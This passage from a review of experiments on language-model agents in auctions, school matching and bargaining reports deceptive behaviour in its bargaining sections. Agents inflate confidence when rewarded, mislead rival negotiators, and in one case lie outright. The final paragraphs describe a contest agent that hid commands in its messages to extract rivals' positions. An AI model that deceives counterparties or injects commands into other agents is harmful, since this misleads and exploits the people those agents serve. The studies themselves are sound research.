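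Experiments with a different task also suggest that models make mistakes. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. They gave each model a valuation and a menu of five or seven bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. The model had to choose the bid with the largest expected profit, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the difference between valuation and bid. An exact calculator could solve every case, so the researchers could trace where each model lost money.

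When the models' reasoning was limited to 768 tokens (word fragments), their wrong answers cost 7% to 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids earned on eBay data. These answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu, the opposite of the usual error in second-price auctions. Arithmetic mistakes were seldom the cause. Often the model had calculated the best bid's value and ranked that bid first, but then chose another.

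In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly ranked option A first but reached its token limit while calculating option E, and answered C, the highest bid. When it had enough tokens to finish, it chose A. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, five of the models closed 91% to 100% of the gap between their results without reasoning and the calculator's. If the models had preferred high bids for strategic reasons, giving them more tokens to calculate should not have removed that preference.

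Part of Phi-4-mini-reasoning's loss arose because the software asked for a choice before marking the reasoning as finished. When Khaleti and colleagues marked it as finished first, the model recovered 84% of the gap instead of 42%, with the same reasoning text. A model can therefore misreport even after it has finished reasoning.

Language models misreport when they are rewarded for it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reported their confidence in an answer. The experiment changed only the stated rewards and kept the answer, the evidence and the initial confidence fixed. When the rewards depended on being selected for high confidence, reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still rose by 0.070 when the models also faced a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Hoshino and colleagues likewise found beneficial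 misreports in the Boston mechanism.

The misreports in these experiments therefore have different causes. Models inflate their confidence because doing so is rewarded. Most of the underbidding in second-price auctions earns the bidder nothing, and it shrinks when the prompt explains the payment rule more clearly. Stronger incentives to be honest would do little to reduce that underbidding, because honest bidding is already the best choice and the models do not identify it as such.

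### Recall and reasoning

A model that bids its valuation in a second-price auction may have worked out why that is best, or it may be recalling the textbook answer. The auction is among the best-known examples in economics, and its solution fits in one sentence. Claude Sonnet 5's failure with the "price to win" wording strengthens the concern that models are recalling the answer. It bid perfectly when the prompt used the familiar phrase, but applied another well-known formula when the phrase was missing.

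Evidence from games other than auctions is mixed. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The model did perfectly on textbook games with familiar names. On unnamed games with random payoffs, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Even these rates count the best of four attempts.

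The unnamed games are less familiar and can also be harder, since their solutions often require players to randomise with particular probabilities. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the model's poor results. In the smallest games, choosing the action with the best worst case succeeded 72% of the time, about twice as often as the model. After the model was trained on games with two or three actions, its success rate on games with five rose from 2% to 61%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the original model relied on recall but could learn an approximate method of calculation.

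By contrast, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found that models played games such as tic-tac-toe and Nim about as well after the rules were rewritten to make each game look unfamiliar while keeping its structure. This held even under the heavier rewrites, where the models named the original game much less often. If their errors had come from badly remembered strategies, their play should have worsened once they no longer recognised the game.

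The menu experiment by Khaleti and colleagues shows that even small models can find a good bid without having memorised it, since the best bid depends on the numbers in each menu. But the prompt gave the formula for expected profit, so the models only had to calculate and compare profits and did not have to derive the formula from the auction's rules.

A test for auctions would have to change the wording and the correct answer separately. For example, an experimenter could make the winner pay half of the highest rival bid. A bidder with a valuation of 10 should then bid 20. If the highest rival bid is 16, winning costs 8 and earns 2, a profit that a bid of 10 would miss. If it is 24, winning would cost 12 and lose 2. The argument is the same as for the ordinary second-price auction and hardly any longer, but the textbook answer of bidding one's valuation is wrong.

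The experimenter could then present both rules twice, once in familiar auction language and once as a different kind of decision, such as choosing a limit on an application form, without the words "auction" or "bid".

| Rule and wording | Best report for a valuation of 10 | Expected from recall alone | Expected from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, familiar wording | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary rule, disguised | 10 | No reliable answer | 10 |
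| Half-price rule, familiar wording | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Half-price rule, disguised | 20 | No reliable answer | 20 |

The half-price rule in familiar wording is the most revealing test, because a model that relies on recall would bid a different amount from one that reasons from the rule. The ordinary rule in disguised wording is less decisive because a model might still recognise the auction, so GPT-5's perfect bids under the "price to win" wording are encouraging but don't prove that it reasoned from the rule.

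If an agent only bids in standard second-price auctions, it may not matter whether it remembers the best strategy or derives it, because it earns the same either way. It matters when a platform adds a fee, a discount or an unusual payment rule. An agent that relies on recall would then keep bidding its valuation, and its bids would look honest but cost its user money.

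## Experiments with language models in matching markets

A bidding agent can miss the best bid by a few cents, but the smallest change an agent can make to its user's true ranking of schools is to swap two of them. One swap can also move other applicants to different schools. In two sets of experiments, language models ranked honestly most of the time when honesty was the best choice. They also often misreported under the Boston mechanism, usually without ending up worse off.

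### Three further procedures

The experiments use three procedures besides deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism. *Random serial dictatorship* puts the applicants in a random order, and each in turn gets the free place they ranked highest. It is strategy-proof because an applicant's ranking affects only which free place they get when their turn comes.

*Top trading cycles*, described earlier for people who own items, is also strategy-proof. In the version for schools, each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority, so students in a loop effectively trade priorities.

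*Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* corrects a kind of waste in deferred acceptance. Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Student 1 ranks them B, A, C, and students 2 and 3 both rank them A, B, C. A's priority order is 1, 3, 2 and B's is 2, 1, 3. Ordinary deferred acceptance runs as follows:

1. Student 1 applies to B, and students 2 and 3 apply to A. A holds student 3 and rejects student 2.
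2. Student 2 applies to B, which rejects student 1.
3. Student 1 applies to A, which rejects student 3.
4. Student 3 applies to B without success and ends at C.

Students 1 and 2 each end up at the school the other prefers. Student 3's application to A pushed student 2 out of A, but student 3 didn't get the seat either. The adjusted procedure looks for such an applicant, called an *interrupter*, removes the school from that applicant's list and runs deferred acceptance again. Student 1 then gets B, student 2 gets A, and student 3 still gets C. Hoshino and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of students in New York's school match could have gotten into a school they ranked higher.

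With the adjustment, the procedure is no longer strategy-proof. Suppose student 2's true ranking is A, C, B. If student 2 reports it honestly, they get C, because A prefers student 3 and nobody else has to move. If student 2 instead reports A, B, C, the chain of rejections above takes place, and student 2 gets A.

But this misreport is risky. If student 1's second choice is C instead of A, student 1 goes to C after losing B, and student 3 keeps A. Student 2 then gets B, their true last choice. The procedure still provides a weaker guarantee, which is that a student who learns only the result can never be certain that a false ranking would have done better.

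### How often people rank honestly

People often misreport even when a procedure is strategy-proof. In the laboratory studies that Hoshino and colleagues review, 30% to 70% of participants typically rank honestly under deferred acceptance, and 40% to 60% under random serial dictatorship. Joana Pais and Ágnes Pintér found that 87% to 96% did so under top trading cycles, and attributed the higher rates to the idea of trading being easier to grasp.

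Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten reported in 2024 that people were honest more often under the efficiency-adjusted procedure (65% to 70%) than under ordinary deferred acceptance (45% to 55%), although only the ordinary version is strategy-proof. Many people misreport under the Boston mechanism, but they do it badly. Clayton Featherstone and Muriel Niederle found that participants in a simple market often missed the best false ranking even after repeated practice.

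Larger stakes don't eliminate these mistakes. In 2018 Alex Rees-Jones studied the match that places new doctors in American hospitals, where a ranking can decide where someone works for years. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of the study, a nontrivial share of applicants submitted rankings that conflicted with their preferences, even though the procedure is well known.

### Five applicants and five places

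Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five places and five applicants, all represented by the same model. Every applicant's prompt included the rules and everyone's preferences and priorities, but not the name of the procedure or any indication of whether honesty was best.

The researchers used five sets of preferences and three cover stories, in which applicants sought jobs, high schools or nursery schools. They ran each combination 100 times, which makes 3,000 markets per procedure. The table gives the truth-telling rate, the share of applicants who submitted exactly their true ranking.

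| Procedure | Strategy-proof for applicants | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | about 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | about 70% | about 87% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 87–96% | mostly 70–90% for Gemini |
| Boston mechanism | No | misreporting common | by far the lowest |

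The comparison with people is best for the two versions of deferred acceptance, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and preferences from Cerrone's experiment. The figures in those two rows cover the two sets of preferences where an applicant can gain by misreporting under the efficiency-adjusted version. For the other procedures, the human figures come from experiments with different instructions.

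The models were more honest than people under both versions. They were more honest under the ordinary version than under the adjusted one, the reverse of the pattern in people. Hoshino and colleagues take this as a sign that models respond to incentives more rationally than people do.

A high truth-telling rate is weak evidence of understanding. The prompt contained the applicant's true ranking, so a program that copied it would score 100% under every procedure, including the Boston mechanism, where copying can lose the applicant a place. The sharp drop in honesty under the Boston mechanism is more informative because it shows that the models responded to the rules. The models may also have recognised the procedures from their training text, since their reasoning sometimes included a procedure's name or the fact that honesty was a dominant strategy, neither of which was in the prompts.

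Recognition is a harder explanation to apply to Gemini's results under top trading cycles, which is also a textbook procedure. Gemini was generally less honest under it than under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, while the reverse was generally true of GPT-5.2. A false ranking can never help an applicant under top trading cycles, so these misreports were mistakes. Hoshino and colleagues suspect that the complexity of the rules caused them. The near-perfect results under random serial dictatorship, whose rules fit in a sentence, are consistent with that explanation.

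### The job-market wording

Truth-telling rates were about four percentage points lower on average when the applicants were job seekers than when they were students or parents. The difference came mainly from GPT-5.2, under top trading cycles and both versions of deferred acceptance. The cover story didn't change anyone's preferences or the rules, so it couldn't change the best ranking to submit under the two strategy-proof procedures. One possible reason for the difference is that the models' training data includes a lot of advice about applying for jobs strategically, but the experiment didn't test this.

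The false rankings sometimes made the results worse. A matching is *efficient* here if no other matching would make some applicants better off and none worse off. Top trading cycles always produces an efficient matching from honest rankings. With the job wording, the matching was efficient less than half the time in some conditions.

Deferred acceptance was more robust, with at least 86% of its markets stable in every condition, including those with the job wording. When five applicants each independently report honestly 95% of the time, about 23% of markets contain at least one false ranking. At most 14% were unstable, so many of the false rankings can't have made the matching unstable.

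Hoshino and colleagues also let the models negotiate without a central procedure, by exchanging messages for up to 30 rounds. When software paired them at random in each round, no more than 60% of markets were stable in any condition. When applicants chose whom to contact, the share of stable markets was below about 70% in most conditions, but reached 99% or 100% in three. Deferred acceptance gave much more dependable results, even with the misreports.

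### When false rankings paid

In an exploratory analysis, Hoshino and colleagues compared the place each applicant got with the one they would have got if all five applicants had been honest. Under the Boston mechanism, applicants who misreported usually got the same place or one they liked better. This held particularly for one applicant in one set of preferences, who misreported often, and for two applicants in another set.

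Under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, false rankings rarely led to a better place and often led to a worse one, even in the two sets of preferences where a profitable misreport existed. The earlier example suggests why, since student 2's false ranking leads to either the first choice or the last, depending on which school student 1 ranks second. The models had this kind of information but would have had to trace several rounds of rejections to use it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had misinterpreted the rules or had been too prone to look for a strategy.

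The comparison with a fully honest market doesn't show whether each applicant chose well, because several applicants may have misreported at once. One of them may have got a better place only because another stopped competing for it, and might have got the same place with an honest ranking. A better test would replace one applicant's false ranking with the true one, keep the other four rankings as submitted and run the procedure again. This would measure the manipulation gain directly and require no further answers from the models.

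Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets for language-model agents may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness than markets for people. The Boston results support this, at least for agents with complete information. The case is weaker for the efficiency-adjusted procedure, where the models reported truthfully more often than people did and were often worse off when they misreported.

### Explaining that rejection is safe

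In the matching experiments in *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu and colleagues tested whether better explanations could prevent mistakes under deferred acceptance. They used the same four older models as in their auction experiments. Each market had four students and four schools with one seat each, and the researchers aimed for 50 markets per version of the prompt. Students mostly liked the same schools, so they competed for seats. The prompt also included a general popularity ranking, which does not affect which report is best.

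The researchers measured error as the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order. Four schools form six pairs, so swapping two neighbouring schools gives an error of about 17%. Without extra help, the average error was 4.2%, equivalent to one such swap in every four rankings.

| Addition to the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Rejection only sends a student to the next choice | 0.2% |
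| The possible acceptances and rejections, laid out as a tree | 1.7% |
| Think one rejection ahead | 7.8% |
| Think two rejections ahead | 5.1% |
| Consider what the other students will do | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others expect you to do | 9.1% |
| Be averse to risk | about 18.8% |

The most effective addition was a short statement that begins "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and explains that a ranking decides the order in which schools consider a student, not whether they do. This property distinguishes deferred acceptance from the Boston mechanism. An error of 0.2% is equivalent to swapping two neighbouring schools once in about 80 rankings.

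The prompts to plan ahead worsened the results of GPT-4o and Gemma most. Asking the models to think one rejection ahead raised GPT-4o's error from 1.0% to 4.8% and Gemma's from 2.6% to 12.7%, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such prompts make a model reason strategically about the rejections without helping it work out that strategy is unnecessary.

The wording of the prompts may also have contributed to the errors. The tree reduced the error in all four models, although it describes much the same sequence of applications as the one-step planning prompt. However, the planning prompt ends with a question about whether a rejection affects how the student should rank schools, and the prompts about other students include similar questions. Such questions may hint to a model that the answer is yes. Repeating the planning prompt without its last question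 would show whether planning itself causes the errors.

These results can't be converted into the truth-telling rates that Hoshino and colleagues report. An average error of 4.2% would mean that about 75% of rankings were exactly right if every false ranking contained a single swap of neighbouring options, but about 96% if every false ranking were completely reversed.

### One question at a time

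Zhu and colleagues also replaced the ranking with a series of questions, such as "Among the remaining schools, is *s* your most preferred?" A student who answers yes gets that school immediately. With the priority orders used in the experiment, this version is obviously strategy-proof, so it should help students the way the rising-price auction helped bidders.

The recorded ranking error fell to zero for all four models, but that figure means little because the measure can miss mistakes. If a student's first yes secures a school, the record contains no comparison between two schools, and the software counts this as no error. If a student wrongly says no to their favourite school, that mistake may not appear in the reconstructed ranking either.

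The researchers therefore checked the individual decisions. Claude 3.5 Haiku made 16 errors in 194 decisions (8.2%) and Gemma made 3 in 210 (1.4%), while Gemini and GPT-4o made none. Claude's 8.2% is higher than its 5.8% error rate with complete rankings, but the first is a share of decisions and the second a share of pairs, so the two figures don't show which format works better. Counting the students in each format who ended up at the school that honest answers would have given them would allow a direct comparison.

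In thirteen of its errors, Claude answered no when it should have answered yes. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it stated that a school would remain available after a no, when another student might take it before the next question.

### Agents that learn their preferences

The language models in these experiments started with a complete ranking, but in many online markets, participants learn what they like only by trying it. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) models such a market, for example employers hiring freelancers for a stream of similar tasks. In each round, every employer's agent sends the platform a ranking of workers. The platform runs deferred acceptance using these rankings and the workers' known preferences over employers, and each agent then sees how well its worker did.

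An agent can add a bonus for workers it has rarely tried, as the UCB1 bidders did for bids, and rank workers by the resulting *upper confidence bound*,

average result so far + √(3 log *t* / (2*n*)),

where *t* is the round and *n* is how often the agent has had that worker. In round 100, a worker with an average of 0.7 over 60 tasks scores about 1.04, and one with an average of 0.5 over 10 tasks scores about 1.33. The agent ranks the second worker first although its own data favour the other. Such a ranking may differ from the employer's true preferences, but only as a by-product of learning. The useful comparison is therefore between this method and any other way of choosing what to submit.

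If the platform first rotates all workers among the employers and then asks for one ranking, the usual guarantee for deferred acceptance applies, and each agent should rank according to its current estimates. When agents submit rankings in every round, a false ranking could also benefit an agent later by changing what other agents learn.

Liu and colleagues prove that this has a limited effect if all the other agents use upper confidence bounds. An agent can get a worker better than its best stable match only while some other agent is ranking workers wrongly, and the others correct such errors as they learn. In the simplest case, the number of rounds in which this happens is at most

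5 + 6 log *T* / Δ²,

where *T* is the total number of rounds and Δ is the difference in quality that the other agent has to detect. With Δ = 0.1, the limit is about 8,300 rounds out of a million, or less than 1%. Out of 10,000 rounds it is about 5,500, more than half, so the guarantee offers little reassurance in a short-lived market.

The result rules out significant gains when there is only one stable matching. When there are several, the learning agents may settle on one that is worse for them, and the paper leaves open whether an agent could gain substantially by steering the market to a different one.

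One of the paper's examples shows how they can settle on a bad outcome. Agent 3 wrongly ranks worker 1 above its true favourite, worker 3. It still gets worker 3, but its application to worker 1 pushes agents 1 and 2 from their first choices to their second, as the interrupter did in the school example. Because agent 3 never gets worker 1, it doesn't collect the evidence that would correct its ranking. The losing bidder in a repeated second-price auction stops learning for the same reason.

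Without a platform, agents can mislead one another through their choices. In *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020) study agents that act as employers and approach workers directly. Each agent avoids any worker who was matched in the previous round with an agent the worker prefers. If all workers rank the agents in the same order, an agent gains little by departing from this method, because it can't influence the agents ranked above it. If workers' rankings differ, it can sometimes gain by influencing other agents' choices. In an example with three agents, the third approaches a less attractive worker to keep the first away from the worker they both want, and then gets that worker two rounds later with some probability. For some preferences, its total gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

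Guarantees for more realistic markets came later. *Improved Bandits in Many-to-one Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* (2024) notes that an earlier algorithm for markets where one employer can hire several workers had no guarantee about incentives and reached only the stable matching worst for the learning side.

Incentive compatibility is harder to define when both sides of a market learn. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (2026) calls a learning method incentive-compatible for one side if the market converges to that side's best stable matching when everyone follows the prescribed methods. If there are several stable matchings, the best for one side is the worst for the other, so the methods can't meet this definition for both sides at once.

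### Larger markets and missing information

Hoshino and colleagues chose complete information as the hardest test, because an agent that knows everyone's preferences can most easily find a profitable misreport. That reasoning applies to the Boston mechanism and the efficiency-adjusted procedure, but not to mistakes under strategy-proof procedures, where no misreport is profitable and partial information may mislead an agent as much as complete information. For example, a rumour that a school is popular could lead a model to rank it lower. Zhu and colleagues included a popularity ranking in every matching prompt, so their results can't show how much it contributed to the errors.

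Real applicants to a Boston-style system also have to estimate how many others will apply to each school. Nobody has yet shown that language models can misreport profitably when they have to rely on such estimates. An agent with records from earlier years would know more than a typical family but less than the agents in the experiment.

Market size matters in a similar way. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) tested open-weight models on computing complete matchings and found that performance fell as the markets grew, though less abruptly for models trained to reason. Size alone shouldn't make honesty harder under deferred acceptance, because an honest applicant doesn't need to work out the matching. But finding a profitable misreport requires predicting the matching, so false rankings may backfire more often in a market with hundreds of schools.

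Both sets of experiments let the models rank every option. When the length of the list is limited, as in Chicago, ranking options honestly may not be the best choice even under deferred acceptance.

The experiments also give the agent a finished list of preferences, so they don't test how well it finds out what its user wants. A family might tell its agent that it values a short journey, good music teaching and a school near a sibling's. The agent could introduce more errors in turning this into a ranking than the procedure does, and a truth-telling rate based on a finished list can't measure them.

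Truth-telling rates for applicants also don't measure what schools and employers do before anyone submits a ranking. *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets* (Bailey, 2026) considers participants who deliberately make themselves less attractive. In the earlier two-school example, each student's favourite school prefers the other student. Deferred acceptance gives student 1 school A and student 2 school B, their first choices. If A makes a poor impression on student 1 at an interview, student 1 ranks B first. B then takes student 1 and rejects student 2, who goes to A, so A gets the student it prefers.

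A gets the student it wanted, and every submitted ranking is sincere. Bailey proves that at least one participant on the receiving side can gain in this way whenever there is more than one stable matching, but that applicants never can. An agent that interviews applicants for an employer would have the same opportunity. Hoshino and colleagues' experiment with the central procedures couldn't have revealed this behaviour, because the employers and schools had fixed priorities and no contact with applicants.

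## Theory and experiments on bargaining with private values

Second-price auctions and deferred acceptance give at least one side of a market no reason to misreport. When one buyer bargains with one seller and each knows only their own valuation, no procedure can remove the incentive to misreport for both sides without giving something else up. A negotiator who misstates a limit may therefore serve the user well. In experiments, language models often mislead each other about their limits, but there is little evidence that this gets them better deals.

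### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose a buyer values an item at *v*, and its owner values it at *c*, which we can call the seller's cost. Each knows only their own number. The numbers are independent and can fall anywhere in two known ranges. The ranges overlap, so either person might value the item more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure then has all four of these properties:

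- *Efficient*: the item changes hands whenever *v* is greater than *c*, and never when it is smaller.
- *Incentive-compatible*: honest reporting is a best choice if the other side is honest.
- *Voluntary*: nobody who knows their own valuation expects to lose by taking part.
- *Self-financing*: the seller receives no more than the buyer pays, so no outsider has to add money.

By the revelation principle, the theorem also covers any equilibrium of open-ended haggling, not only procedures that ask for valuations.

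To see why the four properties conflict, suppose *v* and *c* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer gains by understating *v* if this lowers the price, and a seller gains by overstating *c* if this raises it. The organiser could remove both incentives by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported valuation. Nobody's report would then affect their own price, as in a second-price auction. But if *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and someone else has to supply the difference of 0.5, which equals the entire gain from the trade. The subsidy averages 1/6 for each buyer and seller who meet.

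Entry fees can't recover this money. A buyer with a valuation close to 0 or a seller with a cost close to 1 expects to gain almost nothing, and would refuse to pay a fee. A fee that rose with the reported valuation would give buyers a reason to understate it. A different payment rule doesn't help either, because every efficient, incentive-compatible rule gives participants the same expected gains as this one, apart from a fixed fee or bonus.

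A price fixed in advance avoids the problem by giving up efficiency. If the price is 1/2, both sides can accept or refuse honestly, but a buyer with a valuation of 0.9 can't trade with a seller whose cost is 0.6. On average, this price achieves three-quarters of the possible gains from trade. If the buyers' and sellers' ranges did not overlap, for example because every buyer valued the item above 2 and every seller valued it below 2, a fixed price of 2 would have all four properties.

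### Splitting the difference

In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a rule in which the buyer submits a sealed bid and the seller a sealed asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, the buyer and seller trade at the midpoint.

Suppose a buyer with a valuation of 0.8 faces an honest seller whose cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bid of *b* leads to a trade with probability *b*. The asks in those trades average *b*/2, so the price averages 3*b*/4, and the buyer's expected gain is

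*b* × (0.8 − 3*b*/4).

A buyer who honestly bids 0.8 has an expected gain of 0.16. The best bid is about 0.533, which raises the buyer's expected gain to about 0.213. The lower bid reduces the chance of a trade from 80% to 53%, but it also reduces the average price from 0.60 to 0.40. The seller's expected gain falls from 0.16 to about 0.07, so the seller loses more than the buyer gains.

When both sides misreport, each has to allow for the other's exaggeration. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which

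bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

The bid then reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a valuation of 0.6 bids 0.483, a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks 0.517, and they miss a gain of 0.2. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail in this way, but these are the trades with the least to gain, so the equilibrium still achieves 27/32 of the possible gains, or 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, self-financing procedure can do better in equilibrium when *v* and *c* are spread evenly over the same range. The rule also has worse equilibria, including one in which the buyer always bids 0, the seller always asks 1 and they never trade.

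The table gives the average gain over all valuations and costs, including the cases where no trade takes place.

| Reports | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Buyer misreports, seller honest | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 |
| Both misreport, in the equilibrium above | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |

Two users with honest agents would both earn more than two users whose agents misreport. But each user prefers an agent that misreports, whether the other agent is honest or plays the equilibrium strategy.

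Making the agents honest would not remove this incentive. A buyer who values the item at 0.8 could tell an honest agent that the limit is 0.617, and the agent would then place the equilibrium bid.

### Whether misleading a rival pays

Language models usually negotiate with messages as well as prices. A buyer who values an item at $2.50 can offer $2 without saying anything false, but makes a false statement by writing that $2 is the most they can pay. Any sensible strategy includes offers below the buyer's valuation, so evidence of deception has to come from the messages.

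Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied such messages in a version of the split-the-difference game with up to six rounds. In each round, both agents sent a price and a message. They bargained over ten everyday goods, such as a kilogram of rice, which the seller valued at between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer at between $2.10 and $3.00. The researchers varied whether each agent knew the other's exact limit or only its range. Each of five models negotiated 320 times with a copy of itself.

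GPT-5.2, given the conversations and both true limits, rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The table covers the negotiations in which only one side knew both limits.

| Model | Informed seller's share of the gains | Informed buyer's share of the gains | Informed seller's honesty | Informed buyer's honesty |
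|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The informed agents mostly misled their rivals without lying outright. One exception was a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that claimed a minimum price about $1 above its true one, in a negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit. The uninformed agents were somewhat trusting, with credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69 on a scale where 2 is neutral.

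Theory predicts that the better-informed side should get most of the gains, but in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment it got less than half with every model. They attribute this to the uninformed agent opening with an extreme price and the informed agent conceding towards it. A buyer who knows only that the seller's limit may be as low as $1.20 has a reason to start low, while a seller who knows both limits may aim for a price near the middle.

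The informed agents were therefore misleading and also did badly, but they might have done even worse by being candid. The paper also compares models' average honesty with their average earnings and finds that all five earn about half of the available gains. That comparison can't show whether honesty lowers earnings, because a model that plays both sides always averages half of the gains when it reaches a deal. Replaying the same negotiations without the misleading claims would be a better test.

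The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to these negotiations because the ranges of the buyer's and seller's possible values meet at a single point. A fixed price of $2.10 for the rice would have been acceptable to both sides every time, without either reporting its value, so the few failures to agree (at most 2.5% in any condition) were avoidable.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only its own share of the gains. Training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gains, and the buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and the seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In one case the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. When they trained one model to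 play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals and total gains fell by up to 14 percentage points in some conditions.

Rewarding profit alone was enough to lower the honesty ratings. But in the example the paper reproduces, the trained model's prices became more aggressive while its messages stayed nearly as bland as before. The extra profit may have come mostly from the prices, and the judge may have marked an agent down for extreme offers as well as for false claims.

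Other experiments also find frequent deception with little benefit. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports deception rates above 84% among bidding agents. Explicitly permitting deception raised the density of deceptive content in GPT-5's messages from 0.64 to 0.78 without helping it win more often. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analyses 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection. Their deception was more often equivocation than lying, and it rarely improved their chances of winning.

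### Pretending to be a weaker customer

A buyer can also mislead a seller by bargaining as if its demand were lower than it is. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts. The buyer knew whether demand for the product would average 80 units or 40, while the seller thought the two equally likely. They had at most ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. A high-demand buyer can pay less by pretending that demand is low, because the seller then believes there is less profit to share. A buyer whose demand really is low wants to prove it.

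Liang and Xu classified the strategy in each turn and averaged the results by negotiation. High-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8%, compared with an imitation rate of 1.3% for low-demand buyers. Low-demand buyers tried to signal their type at a rate of 64.7%. The difference is in the direction theory predicts, but the models didn't adjust their imitation to the incentives. They imitated low-demand buyers least when the buyer was impatient, which is the opposite of the equilibrium pattern.

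When the buyer made the first offer, high-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6, so a seller could usually infer a buyer's demand from the opening quantity. High-demand buyers ended up with 7.1% less than the most profitable quantity, but this could reflect poor calculation as well as pretending to have low demand.

This result is very different from the honesty scores in *Used Car Salesbots?*, partly because the researchers counted different things. Imitating another type of buyer is one specific strategy, whereas the honesty judge marked down any misleading claim about a limit. Neither figure measures how often language models lie in negotiations generally.

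### Model strength and instructions

Stronger models negotiated more profitable contracts overall in Liang and Xu's experiments. The strongest model from each provider averaged 98.9% of the possible gains, before any cost of delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, but the strongest never did so when bargaining against copies of themselves.

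A model's strength is a less reliable predictor of its share of the gains. As a seller, GPT-5.2 kept about 65% against the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept only 48% when selling to GPT-5.2. But Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, kept only 27% on average when selling to the strongest models from the other two providers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) also describes wide differences in skill among agents bargaining in consumer markets.

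*LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and reached a more negative conclusion. The models opened at extreme prices and adapted poorly to changes in bargaining power, and more capable models did no better. These results are compatible with Liang and Xu's if stronger models are better at calculating a profitable contract but no better at understanding an opponent.

Instructions can also change how agents divide the gains from trade. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was by giving its discount factor, the number by which its payoff was multiplied after every round. Buyers received 71% of the gains on average when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40% when the factors were reversed. The equilibrium shares are about 91% and 13%, so the models responded in the right direction but stayed closer to an even split. The experimental variables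 together explained only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that 15%.

A round between language models takes seconds, so a user can choose this number with little regard to how much delay actually harms them. That gives users another way to profit by misinforming their own agents. But both agents in the experiment saw both numbers, so the results apply to patience that the rival knows about and believes. A secret change to one agent's instructions might have less effect.

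In the largest test of instructions, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 participants each wrote a prompt for a GPT-4o-mini negotiator. The agents then played about 120,000 negotiations against one another. The published version, according to MIT Sloan, covers more than 180,000. Agents with warm, friendly prompts reached more deals but claimed less of the value in each, while agents with dominant prompts claimed more.

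The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that got rival agents to reveal their bargaining positions. It then asked "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever an offer was worse than the position it had extracted. It used neither warmth nor a clever lie about its own limit. The rivals rated the experience among the worst in the competition. The overall winner planned its negotiations in detail and included safeguards against revealing its own strategy.

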